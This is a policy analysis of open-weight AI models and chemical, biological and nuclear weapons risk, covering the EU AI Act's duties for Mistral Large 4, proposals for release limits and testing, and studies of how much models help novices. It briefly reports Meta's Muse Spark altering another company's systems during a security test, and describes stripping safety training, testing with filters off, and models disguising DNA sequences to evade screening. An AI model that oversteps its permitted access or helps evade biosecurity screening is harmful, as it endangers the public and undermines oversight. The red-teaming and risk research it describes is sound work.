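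The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the Commission, but may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations as posing systemic risk, which could matter for a small model that is unusually good at biology.

| Duty | Closed model, no systemic risk | Open-source model, no systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
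|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy and summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Testing, including by simulated attackers | No | No | Yes |
| Assessing and reducing systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Reporting serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity for the model | No | No | Yes |

Mistral does not appear to have published how much computation it used to train Large 4, but the amount can be estimated from the company's other figures. It used 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, each of which can do about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second at a precision common in training. If the chips worked at 40% of that speed, together they did about 3.3 × 10^23 operations a day, enough to pass the threshold in about a month.

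The model's size gives a second estimate. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, or fragment of text, that the model processes. Large 4 uses 49 billion parameters at a time, so it would reach 10^25 operations after about 34 trillion tokens. Alibaba trained an earlier Qwen generation on 36 trillion. Mistral also used a good deal of reinforcement learning on Large 4, in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback, and this counts towards the total. Large 4 is therefore probably above the threshold, though only Mistral and perhaps the Commission know for certain.

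### What the Commission can do

Developers can publish a model without the Commission's permission. The Commission's AI Office supervises them, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models itself, and require developers to reduce risks. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

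A recall order can't recover copies of published weights, so the Commission's real opportunity to intervene is before release. It had that opportunity with Large 4, which Mistral offered as a hosted preview on 6 October, 23 days before publishing the weights. If the preview counted as putting the model on the market, which seems likely, the systemic-risk duties already applied while Mistral could still withhold the weights. The Commission does not appear to have said whether it examined Large 4 in those weeks.

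The Act covers any company that offers a model in the EU, so Moonshot and Amazon have the same duties as Mistral. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's safety training takes a tiny fraction of that, so the original developer has to plan for it.

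### The Code of Practice on weapons

The Act gives little detail on how a developer should assess systemic risks. The details are in the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* from July 2025, whose safety chapter was written by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025). Following the code is a recognised way for a developer to show that it complies with the Act, and a developer that refuses has to show this by other means.

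CBRN is one of four risks that signatories must always deal with, alongside loss of control, hacking and harmful manipulation, as *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, points out. For weapons, the developer has to

- work out how the model could make it significantly easier to design, obtain or use them, or make an attack significantly worse;
- set levels of risk in advance, and decide which are acceptable;
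- test the model with methods at least as good as the current best, which may include simulated attacks and trials of how much it helps people;
- add safeguards that can withstand users who try to get round them or train them away;
- hold the model back if the remaining risk is unacceptable.

The fourth step is the hard one for open weights. The Code calls on developers to consider how they release a model, so a safeguard that users can remove with an afternoon of training shouldn't count for much. If a model gives serious help with weapons without its safeguards, a developer that took the Code literally would have trouble justifying releasing it. However, the Code lets each company decide what level of risk is acceptable, subject to the Commission's view of whether the company has done enough.

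The developer must send the AI Office its safety framework, which sets out these procedures, and a report on each model, normally before the model goes on the market. It must publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, according to Europe Alternatives' *Mistral AI*. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also signed, while xAI accepted only the safety chapter and Meta refused to sign. The list of signatories that the Commission published that August included no leading Chinese developer.

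### What Mistral has disclosed

Mistral had no public safety framework in June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) stopped collecting evidence, and it appears not to have published one since. So there is no public statement of how much help with a biological or chemical weapon a model would have to provide for the company to withhold it. Under the Seoul commitments of 2024, Mistral and other companies promised to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025. Mistral missed that deadline, and *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the American evaluation group METR, still included it among the companies without a framework in December 2025.

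There is equally little public evidence of testing. For its index, the Future of Life Institute looked for biological and chemical evaluations of each company's main model. It marked Mistral Large 3 "Not Mentioned", as it did the models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Mistral came last of nine companies overall. The institute campaigns for stricter AI rules, and its ranking partly reflects companies' willingness to share information. Mistral was one of four that did not answer its survey. A company may run tests without publishing them, but outsiders can't take unpublished tests into account.

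More is public about Large 4, but nearly all of it concerns hacking. Before the release, Mistral gave security companies, vetted partners and "state authorities" a version with reduced moderation and stronger hacking abilities. It did not say which states were involved, or whether anyone asked about pathogens. Mistral reports that the final model refused 96.6% of malicious hacking requests in three public test sets, compared with 94% for Kimi K3 and 51% for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The figure for Large 4 is for the model before anyone has altered it, and no equivalent figure for weapons requests seems to be public. A fuller technical report is still to come, according to KIberblick.

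Newswav's *Mistral AI models '60 times more prone' to generate child sexual exploitation* reported that in 2025 a security company found two Mistral models 18 to 40 times more likely than leading American ones to give dangerous CBRN information. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes a small open model, released since then, that checks text and images against a written policy. A business can run it alongside a chatbot, but someone trying to make a weapon won't use it.

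The model card for Medium 3.5, quoted by ConductAtlas, says that those who deploy the model "bear primary responsibility" for safety controls specific to their use. This gives no protection when the person deploying the model intends to cause harm, though it is a sensible division of responsibility between a software supplier and a hospital.

### Does a regulator in Brussels make French promises more credible?

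If France told other governments that it takes reasonable care over Mistral's releases, it could add that the European Commission provides an outside check. The Commission has sole power to enforce these rules, its members may not take instructions from any government, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to a dangerous model. France can't call off an investigation. By contrast, the White House can change or drop its August framework at any time, and Chinese regulators answer to the same leadership that promotes the models.

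But the Commission, even if it is independent of Paris, wants Mistral to succeed almost as much as Macron does. The EU has its own programme to raise €200 billion for AI and plans for a European frontier model, and a heavy fine on Europe's best-known AI company would hurt both. France also has a representative on the board of member states that the Commission must consult before it evaluates a model, and France showed in the 2023 negotiations how hard it will push for Mistral.

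Secrecy is a bigger problem. Mistral's framework and its report on Large 4 may both be in the AI Office's files, and they may be excellent. But the Act requires officials to keep such documents confidential, so Japan or Brazil would have to trust that the Commission had read them carefully. Today, France can offer evidence that a law exists and that an independent body can enforce it. This is worth more than a voluntary pledge and helps show reasonable conduct, but it isn't evidence about the model itself.

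The Commission could change this by publishing a short finding on each systemic-risk model, stating whether the developer had tested if the model would help with CBRN weapons once its safeguards were removed. France could also act without Brussels. Since January 2025 it has had a national institute for evaluating AI, steered in part by the office that coordinates national defence and security for the prime minister, and its defence laboratories have extensive expertise in chemical and biological agents. The institute and the laboratories could test Large 4 without anyone's permission because its weights are public.

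### Has Mistral been too far behind for it to matter?

A more reassuring explanation for the silence on weapons is that Mistral's models have been too weak to need such tests. Before Large 4 came out, the Centre for Future Generations put Mistral 6 to 12 months behind the American and Chinese leaders. In *Le Chonk on the Scales*, Maier (2026) calls the new model "Big, Open and Mid-Pack". Mistral says Large 4 scored 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding agents, and narrowly beat the other open models it compared. In a later comparison by Amazon, Large 4 was far behind Kimi K3.1 Pro on that test and even further behind on scientific tasks.

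On this view, France has never had to choose between backing Mistral and meeting its treaty obligations, because anyone who wanted dangerous help would download a more capable model. That has probably been true so far, since no Mistral release has led to a public dispute with another government over weapons.

A model that trails the leaders can still be dangerous, because the leaders keep advancing. By the spring of 2026, several American developers had decided that their models needed special protection against biological and chemical misuse. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High" for such risks, and Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark, without safeguards, would contribute substantially to an attack. Chavez reports that Meta's AI chief called Muse Spark in its current form "not suitable for open sourcing". Large 4 came out about half a year later. If Mistral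 is 6 to 12 months behind, Large 4 could be close to the level at which its competitors became worried, and Mistral released it without the server-side filters those competitors rely on.

The low score on scientific tasks, by contrast, may well mean that Large 4 is harmless in this respect. But a coding-agent benchmark is a poor guide to virology, and the only direct evidence would be a CBRN test, and Mistral has not published one. France also can't rely for long on Mistral's distance from the frontier as a defence, because French investments, contracts and data-centre plans are meant to bring the company level with the leaders. Stock already calls Large 4 "a turning point for Europe".

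## The case for a capability limit on open releases

None of the three governments has said how dangerous a model would have to be before it stopped encouraging companies to publish the weights. Critics think that a government can't keep its commitments against weapons assistance without such a limit. Put as an argument, their case has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can undo the release of a model's weights.
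2. Some published models will give serious help to people who want to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.
3. A government that encourages the release of such models, knowing this, cannot claim to be preventing assistance.
4. So a government must stop promoting open releases above a stated level of dangerous ability.

Few critics defend every premise, and most want more than the conclusion asks for.

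### Which premises the critics rely on

Hardly anyone disputes that an open release is permanent, and even the companies behind the July industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) concede it. Permanence alone doesn't justify a limit, since chemistry textbooks can't be recalled either, but it makes releasing a dangerous model a much worse mistake than withholding a harmless one. A developer that withholds a harmless model loses customers but can still publish it later, while a dangerous release can never be withdrawn. Özcan and colleagues rely heavily on this difference. They accept that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but think that waiting for clear evidence of harm "could be a costly mistake".

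The claim that some models will give serious help is much more disputed. In *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, Kim (2026) makes it central to the case for American action. Kim argues that would-be bioterrorists used to fail for lack of expertise, as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo did with anthrax in 1993 despite having money and motivation, and that AI is removing this obstacle. Supporters of open models often reply that the state can still guard the materials. As a counterexample, Kim cites an illegal laboratory that police and the FBI raided in a Las Vegas house in January 2026. Its operator had run another in Reedley, California, and the authorities had known of a possible Las Vegas connection since 2023. The case shows how long a private laboratory can escape notice, though it doesn't show that anyone was building a weapon.

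Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, thinks critics exaggerate the danger because biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, being unpredictable and liable to infect the attacker, and AI doesn't change that. Lewis counts only two attacks, one on a salad bar and one in a subway car, and omits the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. The argument applies better to armies, which want weapons they can control, than to a person who doesn't care who dies.

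Someone could also accept that open models will lead to deaths and still oppose a limit, because outside researchers need the weights to study how advanced AI might escape human control. That trade-off may be reasonable for someone weighing all the risks of AI. But a government would struggle to use this argument as a defence, because the weapons conventions make no exception for assistance that does some good elsewhere.

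Critics say the least about what a government may claim for itself, because most of them argue from public safety rather than treaty law. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* comes closest to addressing this, by examining how mistakes by governments, as well as by developers and distributors, might contribute to an AI-enabled terrorist attack. But a government can mistakenly contribute to an attack without assisting it in the legal sense.

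The phrase "knowing this" is also ambiguous. Every government knows that some future model will probably be dangerous, but it may not know whether next week's model is. This general knowledge doesn't make all promotion wrong, but by the reasoning of the Bosnia judgment it does oblige a government to test models. If a test shows that a model gives novices serious help with a pathogen, the government can't keep promoting that model and still claim to be preventing assistance.

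At that point, ending promotion would not be enough. If a ministry withdrew its grant but let the company publish anyway, it would no longer be supporting the release, but the release would still happen. This is why most of the proposals restrict the release itself.

### Withholding the most dangerous models

The simplest proposal is that developers should publish models below a capability threshold and withhold those above it. Özcan and colleagues write, "If a model cannot be released safely, it must not be released at all." Huang Li has proposed a similar limit in China, which would bar publication of weights that could help someone synthesise the components of a weapon. Kim sets out four classes of American measures, three of which would apply only if the government concluded that open models posed an unacceptable risk. Kim hopes that better safeguards will make them unnecessary.

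*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, describes how OpenAI once applied a limit of this kind to itself. In July 2025 the company delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss for more safety tests. It trained the model to perform malicious tasks, to see what a wrongdoer could do with it. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models and released it. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

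OpenAI was right to test an altered version of its model, since that is what a weapon maker would use. But it considered only marginal risk, so its limit would rise whenever a less careful company published a stronger model. A fixed limit would avoid this, but once one developer had crossed it, the others would add very little protection by observing it. Either kind of limit works well only if most leading developers follow it.

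A common objection is that nobody can measure dangerous ability precisely enough to draw a line. For example, in 2025 Anthropic flagged its closed model Opus 4 for potentially high CBRN risk, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues use the pair to show how inconsistent developers are, but they acknowledge that those benchmarks don't match Anthropic's undisclosed risk measures. A regulator who relied on general scores would not have known whether R1 was more dangerous than Opus 4 or much less so.

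Lee (2026) offers a partial answer in *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, which proposes an "if-then" framework for AI systems built for biology. The framework matches each hazardous capability to a policy response, including steps officials can take before the capability arrives. A government using this framework wouldn't need a single exact capability limit. It could respond to an uncertain test result with more tests and a short delay, and refuse the release if the result clearly showed a hazardous capability.

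Governments already use imprecise limits. Countries set different blood-alcohol limits for drivers, and none claims that a driver just under the limit is safe. A capability limit on open releases is comparable only if tests for weapons assistance measure the real danger as reliably as a blood test measures drunkenness. Whether they do remains in dispute. Because a release is permanent, there is a good case for setting the limit cautiously in the meantime.

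### Making market access depend on tests

Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes letting any company offer a model in the United States if it passes tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control. The same rule would apply to American and Chinese models, whether open or closed. Testing would continue after release, and a model with a newly discovered flaw would be removed from the market. China could hardly object in principle, because it already makes foreign developers pass its content checks before they serve the Chinese public. The testers might be an industry body under government supervision, as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested, or auditors approved by CAISI.

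MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, wants the government to ban models that fail its risk review. MacCarthy relies less on the permanence of a release than on the principle that a company should have to reduce a model's risks whether or not it later publishes the weights. In August Meta disclosed that its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 had altered another company's systems during a security test. Meta was also planning to publish the weights of a newer version, 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason to exempt version 1.2 from testing just because Meta plans to publish its weights.

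Opponents say such a ban would stop only law-abiding companies. MacCarthy answers that governments outlaw plenty of things that only wrongdoers will then have, such as guns, and that the law can reach the companies through which people get models. Hugging Face distributes the files, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out the servers. Enforcing a ban at these companies would keep a dangerous model out of American products and probably deter casual wrongdoers. It would do much less to stop someone who already had a copy or rented servers abroad, and MacCarthy concedes that offshore hosts are a real gap.

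The rule could do more good by influencing developers before they publish. Kimi K3's licence requires hosting businesses with revenue above $20 million a year to make a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. Moonshot therefore stands to earn money from large American hosts, which would give it a reason to make sure its next model could pass an American test. The rule would not give that incentive to a developer that expected no income from the American market.

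*Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes a tougher policy aimed at China. The US government would test Chinese models, publish the results, turn them into standards and then restrict American companies' use of models that fell short. It estimates that a well-equipped CAISI would cost $60 million a year, far less than the cost of training a leading model. But the proposed tests would measure backdoors, resistance to manipulation and alignment with a foreign adversary. A model could do well on all of these and still help someone make a nerve agent, so the restrictions would prevent weapons assistance only if the tests covered it.

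The main objection to any national limit is that users would switch to another country's models. A third article at Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would shift the spread of open AI towards Chinese models, and Hedlin expects the same. This is a persuasive argument against a general ban, but a limit on dangerous capabilities would not affect most models. Hospitals and start-ups rarely need a model that can guide a novice through making a virus.

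Raschka's figures also suggest that an American or French limit would seldom apply at first, and so would achieve little at that stage, because Chinese companies publish the most capable open models. China's limit would matter most, unless an American or French model turned out to be unusually good at biology.

Brookings warns that bans on Chinese models would weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation, and compares them with America's punitive tariffs on Chinese electric cars. Beijing would find it harder to object to a test that American companies also had to pass.

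### Releasing in tiers

Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of access to models, rather than a choice between publishing and withholding them. Most models would stay open to everyone. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but was valuable to science, credentialed researchers could apply to download it, much as they apply for medical records from UK Biobank, a large health database. Others could experiment with it in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. The most dangerous models might never reach the public. As safeguards improved, developers could open the more restricted tiers to more people.

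Biosecurity specialists have reached a similar view about the data used to train biological models. Yassif, of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, argues for tiered access, with stronger security for riskier data, rather than an all-or-nothing approach.

The tier that lets researchers download the weights is the weakest. In February 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and within about two weeks somebody had posted the weights online. A single leak turns restricted access into an open release, and the developer may never learn who was responsible. Sandboxes avoid this because the weights stay on the operator's machines, but they give researchers less freedom and need funding.

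Tiers are also one answer to the objection that a limit would leave defenders without the tools attackers have. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) uses the break-in at Hugging Face to show what defenders could lose. The closed models' safeguards could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. By running the Chinese open model GLM 5.2 on its own hardware, Hugging Face analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days, without sending sensitive data to anyone else.

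This objection is strong for hacking, since any company may need to defend itself at an hour's notice and a government could hardly approve them all in advance. Defenders against a pathogen are mostly vaccine developers, hospitals and public health laboratories, which are far fewer and easier to identify, and the authorities already license many of them. A limit that applied only to weapons capabilities, with verified access for these institutions, would hinder defenders much less than a general limit on powerful models.

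### Anthropic's call for mandatory tests

On 27 July 2026, the day Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not prevent attacks, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

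Amodei worries most that authoritarian governments might build the most powerful AI and use it for military dominance or repression. That danger is the same whether or not they publish the weights. His second worry is misuse in cyberattacks or biological attacks, where he thinks open models may carry a higher risk because developers can't monitor or withdraw them.

To address misuse, Amodei proposes mandatory testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with weaker models from start-ups and universities exempt. The tests would determine whether open models are more dangerous. Amodei doubts that wide access helps defenders in biology, because a capable model might quickly help someone weaponize a virus with widely available materials, while vaccines and other defences would take years to deliver.

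This is milder than a fixed threshold. The statement also leaves open what should happen to a model that fails. Unless that is settled, mandatory tests, like the evaluations in the American Action Plan, would not require anyone to withhold a model.

| Proposal | What it relies on most | Models below the limit | Models above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Özcan and colleagues | Release is permanent | Anyone can download them | Verified researchers, a sandbox or no access |
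| Kim | Models will give serious help | No new measures | American measures, if the government finds the risk unacceptable |
| MacCarthy | Open and closed models pose similar risks | Allowed on the US market | Banned from it |
| Anthropic | Permanence, and uplift if tests confirm it | Weaker models exempt from tests | Tests before release, with no stated penalty for failing |

### Who would gain from a limit

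Anthropic sells access to closed models, and cheap open ones take customers from it. Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips out of China and stop companies from distilling American models, which would slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* supports Anthropic's proposal for tests but accuses the company of trying to eliminate open-source competitors indirectly. But commercial interest doesn't fully explain Anthropic's position. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) points out that Google and OpenAI signed the industry letter even though they depend on the same business model.

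The Next Web found an inconsistency in Anthropic's position. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June, the company objected that the capability was widely available from others, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Supporters of open weights make much the same objection to limits on open models. The comparison is fair on marginal risk. But if Anthropic had been wrong about a closed model, it could have switched the model off, which a developer can't do once weights are released.

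The other side has money at stake too. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out servers, so free models bring all three more business. MacCarthy partly credits Nvidia and a new trade group, the Little Tech Association, for the reported exclusion of open models from the August framework. These interests are a reason to want tests by someone with no financial stake, but they aren't evidence about whether biology favours attackers.

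*Responsibility follows control*, a July 2026 essay by a supporter of open weights, asks whether restrictions would improve safety or mainly concentrate power in the largest labs. They could do both. Exempting weaker models and paying for testing with public money would protect small developers. Above the capability limit, though, closed companies could still sell their models behind filters and monitoring, while open developers could not publish theirs, so the most capable part of the market would belong to closed companies.

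Hedlin's plan for promoting American open models could offset some of this. The government would promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models met criteria for performance and safety, and would pay only on delivery. Closed labs could also sell open developers the right to train on their models' outputs. Hedlin wants to expand open-weight AI, but if the government made a weapons test one of the criteria, it would promote open models only up to a capability threshold, without any new prohibition.

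### A common limit for the United States and China

Amodei and MacCarthy both accept that tests need China's cooperation to be fully effective. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper, writing in The Wire China in June 2026, think open-weight models are an unusually good subject for an agreement between rivals. Researchers anywhere can download a published model and check whether it meets a standard, so neither government has to trust the other's word. Both governments also want open models to succeed, and a disaster caused by an open model would turn the public in both countries against the technology. Loke and Casper would begin with a working group of technical and policy experts, which could lead to shared standards for high-risk models and perhaps to red lines.

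Lewis considers such hopes unrealistic. Washington and Moscow negotiated after the Cuban Missile Crisis because leaders on both sides feared nuclear war, and Lewis sees no comparable shared fear of AI. China seems to believe it can manage the risks without pausing development. Lewis adds that in talks on conventional weapons, China was careful to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. Biological weapons are especially hard to control because the equipment has ordinary uses, and earlier efforts even included discussion of restricting breweries.

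The brewery problem is less serious for published weights, because testers can examine the model itself instead of guessing at a building's purpose. They can do so only after publication, so an agreement would have to work by deterrence. A government that let a company break the limit would know that the other side could discover it within weeks.

Lewis's warning about one-sided thresholds is harder to dismiss, and here it applies to the United States. The strongest open models are Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American, so a limit on open releases alone would mostly restrict Chinese companies. Hedlin warns that an American proposal could look like a pretext for holding back China's AI industry unless the United States had frontier open models of its own. Including closed models would be fairer but harder to verify, because Beijing could not download and test a model that stayed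 on American servers.

*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests a neutral international agency that would test American and Chinese models. The agency would have to persuade American companies to give it access to their most valuable products and Chinese companies to submit models before publishing them. MacCarthy thinks access to the American market could give China an incentive to take part, but that Washington gives up this leverage by exempting open models from review. Narrow cooperation has some precedent, since the two countries' police already work together against child abuse networks and online scam centres.

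The September summit produced only two results on AI, the incident channel and a plan for further talks. The working group that Loke and Casper propose would fit easily into those talks, but a common threshold would be a much larger step. The two governments might reach similar limits separately. Uren predicted in July that both would restrict open releases for their own reasons. Since then, China has drafted export controls, and American officials have considered extending their review to open models. If both reviews came to include weapons tests, negotiators would have something to compare. An agreement between the two governments would still leave out Mistral, and Lewis warns that every additional participant makes a deal harder.

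### What still divides the critics from the governments

Much of the dispute is about evidence. A government that thinks today's open models add little to what a weapon maker can already find could accept the critics' reasoning and still see no need for a limit yet. Critics reply that the evidence may come too late, because the first convincing proof could be an attack. The two sides also disagree about whether openness helps defenders more than attackers in biology, and about how much one country's restraint would reduce the help available to weapon makers worldwide. Tests and controlled trials could narrow the disagreement about how much open models help weapon makers, but no laboratory test can show how foreign developers would respond to a limit.

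They also disagree about who should decide. The United States lets developers decide whether to publish, and Trump's June order rules out mandatory clearance. A licensing law would also face a constitutional problem. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech but would still build free-speech protections into any licensing system. In American law, these protections usually require clear criteria, short deadlines and quick access to a court, which a secret framework can't provide.

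Chinese officials could impose a limit at any time, but they have not published one for weapons assistance. France relies on EU rules that let developers of the most powerful models propose their own limits, and Mistral has not published one.

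## How much open-weight models help a would-be weapon maker

On written tests about laboratory work with dangerous pathogens, the best open-weight models now score about twice as high as human specialists. Yet in the largest laboratory trial so far, novices with AI models completed virus-production tasks no more often than novices with only the internet. The test scores are a reason to limit open releases, while the trial result is a reason to wait. Both results can be correct because the tests measure answers to written questions and the trial measured whether novices could complete laboratory tasks.

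### Four kinds of test

Knowledge tests cost the least to run. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, developed several, including the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in virus research. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it picks every true one and no false one. A high score shows that a model can answer questions whose answers are hard to find in a textbook. It doesn't show that a novice could get the same help from the model, because an expert wrote the questions. A novice may not know what to ask, or notice when an answer is wrong.

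In an expert-graded task, a model (or a person using one) writes something longer, such as an experimental plan, and specialists grade it. This is closer to a real project, but the specialists judge only the document, and a plan that looks right to them can still fail in the lab.

Controlled trials measure uplift directly by assigning some novices to work with a model and others to work with ordinary internet access. Comparing the two groups' results shows what the model adds beyond the internet. Most trials, however, assess only written answers.

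A laboratory trial makes the same comparison with real equipment, so it also covers hands-on skills, such as keeping cells alive and uncontaminated. It takes months, and the models are usually out of date by the time the results appear. Researchers supply the materials and use harmless stand-ins, so the trial leaves out much of what a weapon maker would have to do.

Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, reviewed all these kinds of results. They conclude that AI helps people mainly with digital rather than physical tasks, and they advise against comparing uplift figures from different kinds of test.

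### Open models against human experts

In August 2025, OpenAI studied the worst-case risks of gpt-oss using a version trained to perform malicious tasks, and the study became an early template for assessing open releases. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on questions about hands-on knowledge and troubleshooting. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. The best models, open and closed, came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

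Open models have since outscored the experts on similar tests. The American start-up Reflection AI released its first open-weight model, Beam, in November 2026. The accompanying *Beam Model Technical Report* compares Beam with twelve other open models, including Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8 Max and several versions of DeepSeek and GLM. The scores below are percentages of questions answered correctly. The experts could look things up but could not use AI.

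| Test | Specialists | Beam | Best open model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 33 | 48.5 | 59.3 (Kimi K3) |
| Advanced biology problems | 14 | 37.9 | 47.9 (Kimi K3) |
| Virology troubleshooting | 21.1 | 52.0 | 56.4 (GLM-5.2) |
| Laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens | 31 | 61.0 | 61.0 (Beam) |

On the last test, which covers pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential as weapons, even the weakest of the thirteen models scored 48.3%. Closed models outscore the specialists too. In April, SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with its biological filters switched off, and the model beat every human expert score on the knowledge tests.

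Reflection AI also gave the models longer computer tasks, including one that required disguising a hazardous DNA sequence so that screening software would miss it. Kimi K3 averaged 46.2% on this task and Beam 27.9%. The task used only ten sequences, and other AI models graded the results. Nobody ordered any DNA, so a real supplier might have caught all of the sequences. But the American case for promoting open models relies partly on suppliers screening orders, which those models may help people evade.

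Most of the models also refused only a minority of high-risk requests. Reflection AI tested them on 398 such requests from *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of requests that a model should or should not refuse. Beam refused 64.6%, while ten of the other twelve models refused 35.9% or less. Reflection AI's assessment is broader than OpenAI's, but it is further from the worst case because it reports no biology test of a version of Beam trained to stop refusing.

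There is less evidence on the other weapons. For chemical weapons, Reflection AI used one public multiple-choice test. Guessing would score 25%, Beam scored 62.4%, and GLM-5.3 scored highest at 78.2%. The test omits material judged too sensitive to publish, and Reflection AI gives no expert score for comparison. Its safety framework has no category for radiological or nuclear weapons.

The thirteen models in the best public comparison did not include Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open model, or Mistral Large 4, the leading French one.

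### What novices can do with a model

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that AI models greatly improved novices' performance on computer-based biology tasks. Ten people without scientific training worked through biology questions over two months, alternating between using AI models and using only the internet. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds did longer design and programming tasks, each under one of these conditions. Overall, participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert benchmarks.

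The models working alone often did better than the novices using them. This suggests that some of the novices' gain came from passing on the models' answers, sometimes making them worse, rather than from learning to do the work. Not learning the work matters a lot if someone then has to carry out the procedure, but less if they only need the answer. Most of the models were closed, but 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

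Results for planning a whole attack were more mixed. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights asked people with a little relevant education to plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some used a model from the start, some used only a search engine, and some planned without a model and revised with one the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. The researchers confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons, although the experts sometimes rated the model's instructions in other fields as good as a specialist teacher's. Good instructions don't amount to uplift if people with a search engine can do nearly as well, or if users can't follow them.

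The Beam report includes a smaller planning trial. Reflection AI recruited 20 people without scientific education and gave ten an early version of Beam and the other ten Kimi K3. Each had five hours to write a plan for recreating the 1918 influenza virus, which scientists have already done and described. An expert then marked the plans against 14 criteria. Participants with Kimi K3 averaged 6.6 points and those with Beam 0.4. Eight of the ten Kimi users and nine of the ten Beam users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

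Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial can't support that, because it had no internet-only group. It also shows little about how often a novice would succeed. If one of ten participants does well, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. Reflection AI acknowledges the small sample and the outlier, and says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. But it treats the outlier mainly as a reason to distrust the average. For weapons, the outlier may be the most important result, since an attack needs only one person to succeed.

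The strongest evidence for the sceptics is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, had the use of a laboratory in Massachusetts for eight weeks. They had to work out for themselves how to do five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Half had only the internet. The others also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the companies' safety filters switched off, which is roughly the position of someone who downloads an open model.

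Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups called YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. The models produced good step-by-step explanations of procedures, but they often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices couldn't easily spot these errors.

AI may still have helped, however. Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish, and with so few successes, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, and 68.8% of its members learned to grow cells reliably, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran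 from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

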